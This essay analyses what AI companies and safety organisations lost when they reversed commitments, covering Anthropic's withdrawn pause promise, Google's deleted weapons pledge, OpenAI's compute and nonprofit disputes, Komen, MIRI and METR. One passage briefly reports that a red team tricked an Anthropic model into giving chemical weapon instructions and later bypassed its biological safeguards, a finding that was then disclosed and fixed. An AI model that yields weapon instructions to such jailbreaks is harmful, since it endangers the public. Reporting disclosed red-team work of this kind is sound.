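According to Mowshowitz, almost all mainstream coverage described Anthropic as abandoning or walking back its core safety promises, and *The Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments".

The clearest penalty is that people are less willing to believe what Anthropic says next. When Thomas wrote that the company was now committed to reporting on its internal models, Habryka objected to the word "committed", and Mowshowitz proposed "intending" instead. A commenter on Mowshowitz's article no longer took the company's statements at face value. Williams and Freund, who largely accepted Anthropic's reasons, also reported that others had lost trust. Habryka had set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, which Hubinger had thought a substantial possibility. By April 2026 the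 market put the chance at about 0%. People had little expectation of a pause by then, but the figure doesn't measure punishment, because withdrawing the promise was bound to lower it.

There is much less evidence of material losses. Neither Mowshowitz nor Williams and Freund name an employee who resigned over the change, a recruit who turned down a job, or a customer or investor who left. They wrote within about five weeks of the change, which is too soon to settle whether it caused such losses. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September does not settle this either, because his accompanying public warning was about AI companies in general.

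Regulators had little to punish. Laws in California and New York require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, but Anthropic addresses those requirements in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so dropping a voluntary promise from its scaling policy does not necessarily violate them. Evaluation groups such as METR had more at stake, because their tests were supposed to show when the conditions in if-then commitments had been met, but they are allies with little power over a company's income.

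Anthropic also withdrew its promise before any model had required it to pause, which limits what we can learn from the reaction. The penalty would presumably have been heaviest if the company had declared a model too dangerous for its safeguards and then continued anyway. Karnofsky favored an early change partly because he expected a last-minute one to send a worse signal. Because of this selection problem, the mild penalty for an early and open withdrawal is weak evidence of what the penalty would have been for breaking the promise once it applied.

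### Why revenue growth does not settle the question

Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly in 2026, which rules out a penalty large enough to stop its growth. It does not show that the penalty was zero. Measuring the penalty would require knowing how Anthropic would have done without the promise:

audience cost in revenue = revenue if Anthropic had never promised to pause − revenue after it promised and withdrew

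Most of the growth presumably came from better models and rising demand for AI, which would have helped Anthropic whether or not it kept the commitment. Business customers also had little reason to object to a change that made a pause less likely. If some of them bought more for that reason, the gain from the new policy could hide a loss from the broken promise.

Anthropic's dispute with the US defense department over guardrails, also in 2026, makes the comparison even harder. The dispute threatened some of the company's business with the government and its contractors, but it may have attracted other customers and recruits. Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking its word, but in the same article he gave it credit for standing up to the government. He trusted a stand that a company was already taking more than a promise to take one later.

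Suppose, with invented figures, that better models alone would have raised revenue by 100%. The dispute attracted customers worth 8 percentage points and lost customers worth 6, and the broken promise cost another 5. Revenue would then have grown by

100 + 8 − 6 − 5 = 97%

An outsider who saw only the 97% could not tell this apart from a year in which the dispute lowered the figure by 3 points overall and the broken promise had no effect.

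Recruitment would be a better test, because safety researchers had more reason than other applicants to care about the pause. Suppose the share of job offers that safety researchers accepted fell from 70% to 60% after February 2026, while the share among other engineers rose from 60% to 65%. Both groups saw the dispute and the better models, so the 15-point difference between these changes would be a rough estimate of how much the withdrawal lowered safety researchers' acceptance rate. The estimate would be wrong if the dispute impressed one group more than the other. It would also include a substance cost, since some researchers might avoid any company that refused to promise a pause, whether or not it had once made that promise.

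## Other reversals by AI companies

Anthropic announced that it was withdrawing its promise to pause and published its reasons. Google and OpenAI were less open about weakening their positions on safety. Google deleted a pledge without drawing attention to the change, and OpenAI denied making a promise that its safety researchers thought it had made. In response to criticism, OpenAI also dropped a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business, and Anthropic promised to rewrite part of a draft law.

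| | Google: weapons | OpenAI: computing power | OpenAI: nonprofit control | Anthropic: draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | no AI for weapons (2018) | 20% of its computing power for safety research (July 2023) | the nonprofit would give up control (December 2024) | Congress should override some state AI laws (2026) |
| How clear it was | clear on weapons, less so on surveillance | a precise figure with no schedule | clear | detailed text of uncertain status |
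| What changed | Google deleted the pledge (February 2025) | the main safety team got far less, then closed (May 2024) | the nonprofit kept control (May 2025) | Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause (October 2026) |
| Reason given | democracies should lead in AI | none, since OpenAI says it is keeping the promise | talks with civic leaders and two attorneys general | the wording did not match its published proposals |
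| Who objected | privacy and human rights groups | safety staff | former employees, AI experts, Elon Musk | AI safety advocates |
| What followed | public criticism | ten named departures | legally binding conditions | more criticism and a long public reply |

### A pledge deleted and a pledge disputed

In 2018 Google employees protested Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone surveillance. Google did not renew its contract, and it published AI principles that set it apart from Amazon and Microsoft. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a statement by the privacy group EPIC, traces the principles' pledge on weapons to that protest.

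*Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) describes screenshots of the old page of Google's AI principles, which listed weapons under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue". The wording on surveillance was looser, and excluded only technology that gathers or uses information "for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). An outsider who learned that Google was building a weapon could have called it a breach, but to say the same of a surveillance tool, they would have had to argue about which norms it violated.

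Google removed the passage on 4 February 2025. It now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". The new promise is harder to break because Google decides how much oversight is appropriate.

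When reporters asked about the change, Google sent them a blog post that argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" and mentioned how quickly the technology had evolved since 2018. Bicheno (2025) points out in *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others* that the post did not highlight the deletion. Journalists still found it within a day. The change came a few weeks after Google's chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). The new administration may well have been an audience Google expected to welcome the change.

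In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI far more intelligent than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had obtained by then to the problem, spread over four years. Researchers need a lot of computing power to train and test models. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to that amount. What it did receive came through the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter.

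One of these people said that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year by July 2023. It would have owed 20 units in the first year on the first reading, 5 on the second, and 1 or 2 on the third. The third reading would also have been the easiest to meet. If OpenAI's supply had grown tenfold by the fourth year, it could have provided everything it still owed with less than 2% of that year's supply. On this reading, nobody can show before July 2027 that OpenAI has broken its promise.

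The team did not last that long. Its leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI folded the team into its broader research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) named eight more safety researchers who had left by August, including OpenAI cofounder John Schulman.

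The ten departures are the clearest loss in any of these cases, but they are weaker evidence of an audience cost. Leike could have made the same complaint about a company that neglected safety without ever promising anything. Sutskever had seemed to disappear after Sam Altman returned as chief executive in November 2023, so his resignation may have had more to do with the struggle over Altman's leadership than with computing power. Some of the others may have followed their leaders. The broken promise probably contributed, since the researchers had expected the resources and could see that they had not arrived, but the departures alone don't show how much.

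### Two concessions

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed ending that control and turning the arm into a public benefit corporation, the legal form that Anthropic has. Former employees, AI experts and OpenAI cofounder Elon Musk criticized the idea for months, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Backtracks, Says Nonprofit Will Retain Control* (2025). Musk sued, and former employees who said they felt misled supported the suit, The Decoder reports. In April 2025 former employees also petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan.

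On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, conceding the point that mattered most to its critics. In a letter to employees, Altman attributed the decision to civic leaders and to discussions with the two attorneys general (quoted in Fortune, 2025). OpenAI kept the rest of its plan, including much of what mattered to investors, such as the new corporation and the removal of a cap on their returns (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

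Anthropic's concession began when Politico published, on 16 October 2026, a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, and the Commerce Department would have to go to federal court to do so. AI companies could pay the independent evaluators who checked their models, and those evaluators would need no license. The bill would also override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

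Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, and that it could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model.

Whether the draft contradicted Anthropic's earlier statements is debatable. Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government, wrote that since 2024 the company had wanted Congress to override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. Critics thought the draft fell well short of one. But when Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, it had already said that safety was "best addressed at the federal level" and not through a patchwork of state rules. Its preference for federal law was therefore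 not new, and the dispute was about how much protection it would accept in exchange for overriding state laws.

A spokesperson first defended Anthropic's draft bill as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Within four days, Cimino said that Anthropic would update the language on state laws to better match its published proposals. He thought it was probably time to reconsider how large a risk would justify blocking a model, but he defended the role of the courts. Mowshowitz reprints the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) and judges the concession on state laws better than nothing but still unacceptable.

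On 7 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length to continuing criticism. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated his full reply in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes: the team had packaged the text to look like a complete bill, and it had written the clause overriding state laws too broadly. Anthropic had promised seven weeks earlier to update the text, but Amodei was not sure it would draft any new legislative language, and thought an informal framework for lawmakers might work better. He also said that federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, so the critics may have won the argument over state laws even if Anthropic never publishes a rewritten clause.

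### Denying that there was a promise

A state leader who threatens "grave consequences" makes it easier to back down later, because nobody can say exactly what the leader promised to do. A company can get a similar result after the fact by disputing what it promised. When US senators asked OpenAI in 2024 whether it would honor its pledge of computing power, it answered that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that it was still upholding it. Under that interpretation, OpenAI did not break its promise by depriving one team of computing power.

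The reply angered people who had understood the pledge as a promise to the new team. One critic called it gaslighting, but later reread the original announcement and concluded that OpenAI had promised the computing power to a research problem and had expected many teams to contribute. That reading was consistent with much of OpenAI's defense. The critic still thought that OpenAI had violated the spirit of the pledge, but no longer accused it of misstating which team the pledge was for.

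Unlike most vague threats, OpenAI's pledge sounded exact because it gave a figure, 20%. A rival who hears "grave consequences" knows that the phrase is vague and can discount it. In Trager and Vavreck's experiments, people punished presidents more for abandoning specific threats, which should make specific threats more believable. OpenAI's figure may have earned it some of the trust that a specific promise attracts, while the missing schedule left it much of the freedom of a vague one. Recruits and journalists could have cleared up most of this ambiguity by asking how much computing power the team would get in its first year and who would check.

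Denying a reversal works best on people who cannot see what the company does. The superalignment researchers knew how much computing power they had, so a statement about efforts elsewhere in the company was unlikely to reassure them. The team's leaders had resigned by the time OpenAI answered the senators.

Amodei used a different defense. He did not dispute the draft's wording, but he denied that it was a bill in any full sense, or even a first draft of one. That is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's October statement that "this bill" represented Anthropic's proposals. Cimino's explanation at the time was closer to Amodei's, since he called the text a translation of those proposals that left out some of what the company wanted. Amodei also maintained that Anthropic's lobbying had always matched its published positions. Readers who accept this defense would conclude that Anthropic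 corrected a drafting error and should not be penalized for inconsistency.

Amodei supported his account by admitting that he had never read the draft. This made it less likely that he had meant to deceive anyone, but made him look careless. According to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), his reply drew nearly 1.9 million views, and the admission was its most controversial detail. Studies of empty threats suggest that audiences punish leaders who seem incompetent as well as those who seem inconsistent, so a leader who pleads ignorance may be punished for seeming incompetent instead of inconsistent.

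Google defended its reversal with a general argument about democracies. Its old page listed weapons by name, so denying the change would have convinced nobody. Anthropic's employees had a better opportunity to deny a reversal, because most of the older talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities took place in private. The wording of a commitment thus seems to affect how a company defends a reversal as well as how much it suffers for it. A company can deny that it has reversed a vague commitment, but if the commitment was clear, it has to argue that circumstances have changed.

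### Whether conceding drew a penalty

Neither concession seems to have drawn much punishment for inconsistency. The people who had demanded changes mostly complained that the concessions were too small. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's plan, still called the final restructuring "a major loss for the public" in a September 2026 update, although it welcomed the fact that the nonprofit would remain responsible for safety. Mowshowitz likewise objected to what remained in Anthropic's draft. These are substance costs, since critics would have made the same complaints if the companies had proposed the weaker terms from the start.

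Investors had more reason to feel let down by OpenAI. Altman said the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. A chief executive raising money would say this in almost any circumstances, but the claim is plausible here because investors were going to get uncapped returns anyway and the board's chair described the new arrangement as extremely close to the existing one.

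Opponents of regulation attacked Anthropic too, but for a different reason. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that some social media users suspected the company of trying to handicap competitors who give their models away. They objected to Anthropic's influence over the law, so they would presumably have objected just as much if the company had never changed the draft.

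OpenAI and Anthropic were both returning to positions they had taken earlier, so these cases don't show that audiences always forgive companies for conceding. OpenAI had long been under its nonprofit's control, and Anthropic said that its revision would bring the draft closer to its published framework. Each concession made the company's conduct more consistent with its earlier statements, so audience cost theory would predict little or no inconsistency cost. A better test would be a company that dropped a long-held position its supporters liked.

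Anthropic made a smaller concession in June 2026. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company agreed to tell people when it rejected or downgraded their requests because of national security concerns. Users can check this change themselves, so it is easier to enforce than a promise to revise a confidential bill. But it is a weak test of audience costs, because few people would punish a company for telling them more.

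### Who could make a concession last

The attorneys general got the most durable result because they set conditions before accepting OpenAI's new structure, and OpenAI could not undo those conditions by editing a web page. According to an assessment by Not For Private Gain, the corporation had to write the charitable mission into its certificate of incorporation, and its directors may consider only that mission when they decide questions of safety and security. The campaign's update (Not For Private Gain, 2026) adds that a safety committee of the nonprofit's board is supposed to be able to halt the release of a model.

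Public criticism still played a part. Former employees took their objections to officials with power over a charity's assets, who then had to decide whether to act. Musk's lawsuit may have added to the pressure. OpenAI did not mention the suit in explaining its decision, but the company had little reason to credit an opponent in court. The case is therefore clearer evidence that regulators are an effective audience than that courts are.

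In 2018, a protest by Google's staff helped end a military contract and produced a public pledge. The pledge lasted less than seven years. Nobody outside the company had the authority to enforce it, so Google could drop it once its leaders saw more advantage in military work or less danger in a protest. At OpenAI, the departures of 2024 hurt the company but did not bring back the safety team. Employees there had got their chief executive back in November 2023 by threatening to leave together, but employees who resign one at a time give up whatever influence they had inside the company.

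Anthropic's critics won a public concession in only four days without any formal power. The concession was easy to make, because Anthropic only had to promise to change a few paragraphs in a document with no legal force, and lawmakers it wanted to influence were watching. By December even that promise was in doubt. Public criticism seems able to quickly change what a company says, but there is less to stop the company from changing its mind again if the critics don't have a regulator, a contract or a united staff behind them.

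### Reversals that never made the news

All of these cases attracted attention because somebody protested, so they cannot show how often companies reverse themselves without any reaction. Suppose AI companies weaken 50 commitments in a year and people protest against five. A researcher who finds cases by reading the news will see protest every time, although 90% of the reversals drew none. Zhu found that companies left most material changes to their safety policies at least partly unexplained, which suggests that such a researcher would miss many reversals.

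A protest over a broken promise also doesn't show whether the company would have been better off making no promise. OpenAI lost ten safety researchers after it failed to provide the computing power it had promised, but some of them might never have joined the team without that promise. In that case, the promise gained OpenAI several months of their work and then lost it their goodwill, and the net effect could have been positive or negative.

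Google's case allows a slightly better comparison, because Amazon and Microsoft also sell technology to governments but had not made the same pledge. If their military work drew as much protest as Google's did after February 2025, the broken pledge would seem to have added little to the opposition Google faced. But Google's employees had protested against Maven before the pledge existed, so they might have objected more strongly than workers elsewhere even without a pledge.

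## Reversals by advocacy groups and funders

Companies rarely publish figures showing how much a reversal cost them. But large American charities have to file accounts, and some also report how much each fundraising event brings in, so outsiders can sometimes see how a reversal affected donations.

### Komen's retreat over Planned Parenthood

Susan G. Komen for the Cure, a breast cancer charity, raises much of its money through sponsored walks and races. In January 2012 news broke that it would stop giving grants for breast cancer screening to Planned Parenthood, whose clinics also provide abortions. After a public outcry, Komen reversed the decision within days.

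The contribution figures in the table come from The Spokesman-Review's *Komen sees huge drop in donations after dispute*, and the event income figures come from The NonProfit Times' *Komen Race Revenue Limping Along*. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the reported changes.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions (years ending March 2012 and March 2013) | $164 million | $128 million | −22% |
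| Komen's 3-Day walks (2012 and 2013) | about $57 million | $42 million | −27% |
| Komen's Race for the Cure events (2012 and 2013) | about $126 million | about $106 million | −16% |
| The 30 largest US event series, including Komen's | $1,711 million | $1,667 million | −2.6% |

The contribution figures probably understate the fall, because the earlier year included the first two months of the dispute. The Cancer Letter's *Komen Officials Say Charity is Stabilizing Despite 22 Percent Drop in Contributions* gives the same percentage but puts the loss at over $77 million. That implies earlier contributions of about $350 million, a total that may include money raised by Komen's local affiliates.

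Komen's two event series account for $35.5 million of the $44 million that the 30 largest series lost. Their income fell by about 19%, compared with about half a percent for the other 28. Most of that smaller decline came from Avon's breast cancer walk, which lost 15%, possibly because some people confused it with Komen's. This rough comparison suggests that the dispute may have cost Komen nearly a fifth of its event income. Some of the fall might have happened anyway, since participation in San Diego, at least, had been declining for several years.

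Several executives at Komen's headquarters and at least six heads of its affiliates left within six months. In August 2012 Komen announced that its founder, Nancy Brinker, would step down as chief executive. Many donors and local leaders were more upset than before, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Komen CEO's Resignation Only Makes Critics Angrier* (2012). Brinker later held a paid position as chair of global strategy and kept a lifetime seat on the board.

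Komen ended with the policy it had started with, so the unusual part of the fall is a reasonable estimate of the audience cost. But that estimate combines two penalties. Komen could lose people who opposed the cut when it was announced, and then lose people who had welcomed the cut when it was abandoned. Only the second loss is a penalty for admitting a mistake.

In this example with invented figures, two charities each start with 100 units of donations and end with 80.

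| | Charity A | Charity B |
|---|---|---|
| Lost when it announced the cut | 18 | 30 |
| Won back by reversing the cut | 2 | 18 |
| Lost because it reversed the cut | 4 | 8 |
| Final donations | 80 | 80 |
| Donations if it had kept the cut | 82 | 70 |

Reversing left Charity A 2 units worse off and Charity B 10 units better off, but their accounts would look identical. Monthly accounts would help little in Komen's case, because it reversed its decision to cut the grants within days. Peggy Morrison Outon, who ran a center for nonprofit management in Pittsburgh, told The NonProfit Times that restoring the grants gave donors no reason to care about Komen again. If she was right, Komen was closer to Charity A. But she could not know how many more donors would have left if Komen had kept the cut.

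Some affiliates that had publicly opposed the cut then had to answer for it. Laura Farmer Sherman, who ran the San Diego affiliate, spoke at almost 100 events in the following months and tried three times to win back people who told her the relationship was beyond repair. She estimated that 10% of supporters left for good, yet the affiliate's race income rose by about 15% in 2013, when race income rose at only 26 of 119 affiliates. Her explanations may have helped, but race income in Connecticut rose by 67% for no clear reason, so local results are weak evidence of what worked.

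### MIRI's turn to public advocacy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, spent years looking for a technical way to make very powerful AI safe. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy work and public communication ahead of research, which it no longer expected to succeed in time. Later that year it parted ways with its team working on the mathematical theory of agents. Those departures were part of the new strategy, so they are not evidence that staff punished MIRI for changing its mind.

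A donor who had funded MIRI's mathematics had some reason to feel let down. But MIRI had changed its method, not its goal of preventing a catastrophe from AI, so a donor who cared mainly about the goal could see the change as consistent. MIRI was also less exposed to donors' disapproval than most charities. It had reported in 2021 that one anonymous donor had given it about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency, and a group with a gift that large can change direction without first persuading thousands of people.

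MIRI's total income is a poor measure of the penalty for changing direction, because one large new gift could hide the loss of hundreds of small donors. The end of a large existing gift could also be mistaken for many donors leaving in protest. No published estimate seems to separate the donors MIRI lost by changing direction from those it gained.

There is a little evidence about how other people in the field reacted to MIRI's reversal. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), Holden Karnofsky's defense of Anthropic's revised policy, took the reversal as evidence and changed their own view. They said they had stopped regarding technical talent as vastly more important than other kinds, partly because MIRI had given up on solving the full alignment problem.

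Public campaigning also changes which allies a group can keep. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a field that had mostly worked behind the scenes, through jobs in companies and governments. The writer Anton Leicht warned that a popular movement would put reasonable organizations at risk of being associated with "perceived crackpot protesters". An organizer at PauseAI US, which wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, complained that some people in AI safety still saw certain AI companies as "good guys". A group that moves from research to campaigning may therefore lose allies among insiders and gain some among activists. Most of that loss would be a substance cost, because these insiders object to the protests themselves.

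### METR, Apollo Research and if-then commitments

METR and Apollo Research test AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior, so they had a stake in if-then commitments, which depend on such tests. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) predicted that widespread adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe compared with business as usual. But it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and described the policies as a first step. *ARC Evals responsible scaling policies*, a version of the same text posted on a forum under METR's earlier name, was more enthusiastic and called them "one of the most promising paths forward".

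In April 2026 one of the people behind the original post gave up on part of it. *Have we already lost?* (2026) describes the earlier hope that companies would stop development when tests found dangerous capabilities and continue when the worries proved exaggerated, and concludes that this now "seems unlikely to work".

METR as an organization is a less clear case of reversal. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka said that, after the AI companies, METR and Apollo had taken in the most people drawn in by the plan for if-then commitments. Another commenter replied that both groups had substantially moved away from that plan at least a year earlier. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, thought the organization had kept much the same broad aim, which was to work out how dangerous current AI systems are and tell the world. She added that her memory was not great and that she might once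 have put more emphasis on conditional commitments.

On its web page *Published company policies*, which lists companies' safety policies, METR still offers to help companies write them, though it warns that listing a policy is not an endorsement. METR thus seems to have changed its emphasis gradually, without an announcement that anyone could hold against it. The evidence about Apollo is much thinner and consists mainly of remarks by outsiders.

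Habryka guessed that about 60% of the field's talent and funding had gone into plans based on if-then commitments, including work inside companies, and called the effort a huge waste of resources. Karnofsky replied that testing had become popular before anyone proposed if-then commitments, had always attracted more resources than they did, and was useful for other reasons. If Karnofsky is right, the commitments were not why most of METR's donors gave, so those donors had little reason to feel misled. Habryka recalled that the commitments had seemed central in conversations with people thinking of joining METR and Apollo, and in evaluations of grants to both. Neither he nor Karnofsky had counted how many people or how much money the commitments had attracted.

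Even Habryka thought the groups had a good fallback. A test designed to trigger a pause can also inform governments and the public about what a model can do. This should make the reversal less damaging to the groups, because their staff and tests remain useful after the plan has failed. A group that had spent its money drafting pledges for companies to sign would have less to show its donors.

Barnes wrote in the discussion that only two or three of METR's staff had worked full time on technical AI safety before joining. Another commenter named 14 staff members with earlier ties to the field, and Barnes answered that most had been students or had worked on grants, policy or other projects. She added that two of the best known, Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Filan, had joined very recently. METR could therefore recruit experienced people even after it had reportedly changed its strategy. This is evidence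 that potential recruits did not penalize it severely, but nobody in the discussion said how many people had left METR or Apollo, turned down a job at either or stopped donating.

Critics also disagreed about what METR should have learned. Habryka wanted people to campaign for rules that would slow AI development immediately, such as legal liability for harm or a moratorium on new data centers. Karnofsky thought the lack of political will was an even stronger argument against campaigning for an immediate pause. A group that admitted its old plan had failed would therefore face criticism whatever new plan it chose, and much of that criticism would be about the new plan.

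### People who said they had been wrong

Experiments suggest that people overestimate how harshly their own side will treat them for changing their minds. In one case from the 2026 discussion, a person who had been more hopeful about responsible scaling policies told Habryka that his view had "aged better than mine" and promised to write about how and why they had been wrong, though they still disagreed with significant parts of what Habryka was now saying. The conversation moved on to METR's strategy and staff, and nobody visibly attacked the person for conceding.

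Corrections of fact went just as smoothly. Habryka had cited a report that someone had tricked an Anthropic model into giving instructions for a weapon. A commenter pointed out that it was a chemical weapon and that Anthropic's protections at the time covered only biological ones. A member of the team behind the report apologized for missing the footnote that said so. The team had later bypassed the biological protections too, the member added, after roughly 40 hours of work, and had told Anthropic, which fixed the problem. Barnes edited her comment to say that she had overstated how few safety researchers METR had hired. Her critic agreed with the correction but still disagreed with her about which kinds of talent mattered.

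Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had a harder time. *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) argued that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy and that good scaling policies were a necessary first step. In 2026 he agreed that people should place less hope in these policies, because his argument had always depended on governments turning them into regulation. But he defended his old statements about when Anthropic would pause. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then uses a clause in its privacy policy to change the promise and share them. Mowshowitz appreciated Hubinger's concession about the policies but sided with Habryka about the old statements.

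His colleague Sam Bowman admitted that Anthropic had misjudged the political environment, and described the new policy as an attempt to find out which firm commitments had the most influence. Habryka supported finding this out, but objected that a company trying out different commitments had not made a firm one.

The people who conceded had an easier time than those who defended their record, but conceding may not be why, because they also had less to answer for. Hubinger spoke for a company that had benefited from its promise, and he had called a critic's doubts lazy. The unnamed commenter had apparently just made a bad forecast.

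Commenters had mixed reactions to Karnofsky. Habryka described most of his dealings with Anthropic on the subject as terrible, but made an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments had seemed clear and consistent over the years. Another commenter disagreed that he had been consistent, citing his earlier report in favor of if-then commitments. A third thought readers had paid too little attention to his financial interest in Anthropic, whose president is his wife. Whatever a person's real reasons, an admission of error is less persuasive when the new position is also more profitable for them.

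An apology does not erase a bad forecast either. Mowshowitz thought that people who had predicted the commitments would fail should gain credibility and people who had trusted them should lose some. He applied the rule to himself, promising to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever made a real sacrifice by pausing for a long time, and he asked readers to remind him. This ties his hands in an unusual way, since he would be penalized for not admitting a mistake.

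Judging people's past positions like this requires a record of what they said. Readers of Mowshowitz's article argued about whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, who claimed never to have believed in Anthropic's policy, had said so beforehand. Some offered their memories of his views, and one objected that hindsight and selective reporting make such memories unreliable. People who publish clear forecasts are therefore easier to punish than people who share their doubts in conversation. Hedging also makes people harder to punish. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), one participant called Anthropic's policy an "RSP IOU on the most important questions" and thought this was "probably ok-ish". Someone who endorsed the policy in those terms had little to retract three years later.

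These exchanges took place on forums whose members admire people who change their minds. They also leave out anyone who expected a heavy penalty and kept quiet. People who admit a mistake might later miss a job or a grant without learning why, and no study appears to have followed their careers.

### One funder or thousands of donors

Komen, a funder as well as a charity, reversed itself in front of a large public. AI funders usually have a much smaller audience. The best-known change of position by one of them is Karnofsky's. In 2012, when he ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, he advised against donating to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. In 2016, when he ran Open Philanthropy, he explained publicly that he now thought the risks from advanced AI were much more important than he had believed. Open Philanthropy made those risks a priority and gave MIRI $500,000 that year.

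Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, so it did not have a large group of donors who might leave. Its reversal also moved it toward the view of the people who cared most about the subject. The case shows that a funder can openly reverse itself and continue operating, but it provides little evidence about the penalty for a reversal that supporters dislike. A funder that publicly abandoned an AI policy its grantees favored would be a better test, but no well-documented case seems to exist.

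A group that depends on one funder faces a different risk from a group with many small donors. Suppose, with invented figures, that two groups each have a budget of 100 and would have to close if it fell below 70. Any donor has a 20% chance of leaving after an unexplained reversal. One group has 1,000 equal donors and cannot talk to them individually. The other has a single funder and can reduce the chance of losing it to 5% by privately explaining its reasons.

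| | 1,000 small donors | One funder, no explanation | One funder, private explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss of income | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Chance that the group closes | almost none | 20% | 5% |

On average, the group with one funder loses far less, because an informed funder can judge the new evidence instead of relying on headlines. But it still has a 1 in 20 chance of closing, a risk the other group hardly faces. Leaders who would rather lose a fifth of their budget than run that risk might keep a policy they know is mistaken. Asking the funder first would reduce the risk, but it would also reveal the leaders' doubts.

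The table is based on the assumption that small donors decide independently, but Komen's supporters all heard the same news in the same week, so many could leave together. They also raised very unequal amounts. In San Diego in 2013, fewer than 300 of the 12,000 participants raised $1.5 million of the $2.3 million total, or about 65%. So a charity with thousands of supporters may be able to explain a reversal personally to the few hundred who matter most to its budget.

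Private explanations also make the penalty harder to measure. A foundation can let a grant expire without giving a reason, and the group that loses it may not complain because it might want to apply again. If nobody protests after a group with one funder changes its position, outsiders cannot tell whether the funder was persuaded, is waiting for the grant to run out, or has already cut the next one.

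Money can also discourage a group from criticizing someone else's reversal. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might review the company's risk assessments, which makes it harder to find an impartial reviewer. A nonprofit hoping for those donations would have a reason to soften its criticism if Anthropic broke another promise.
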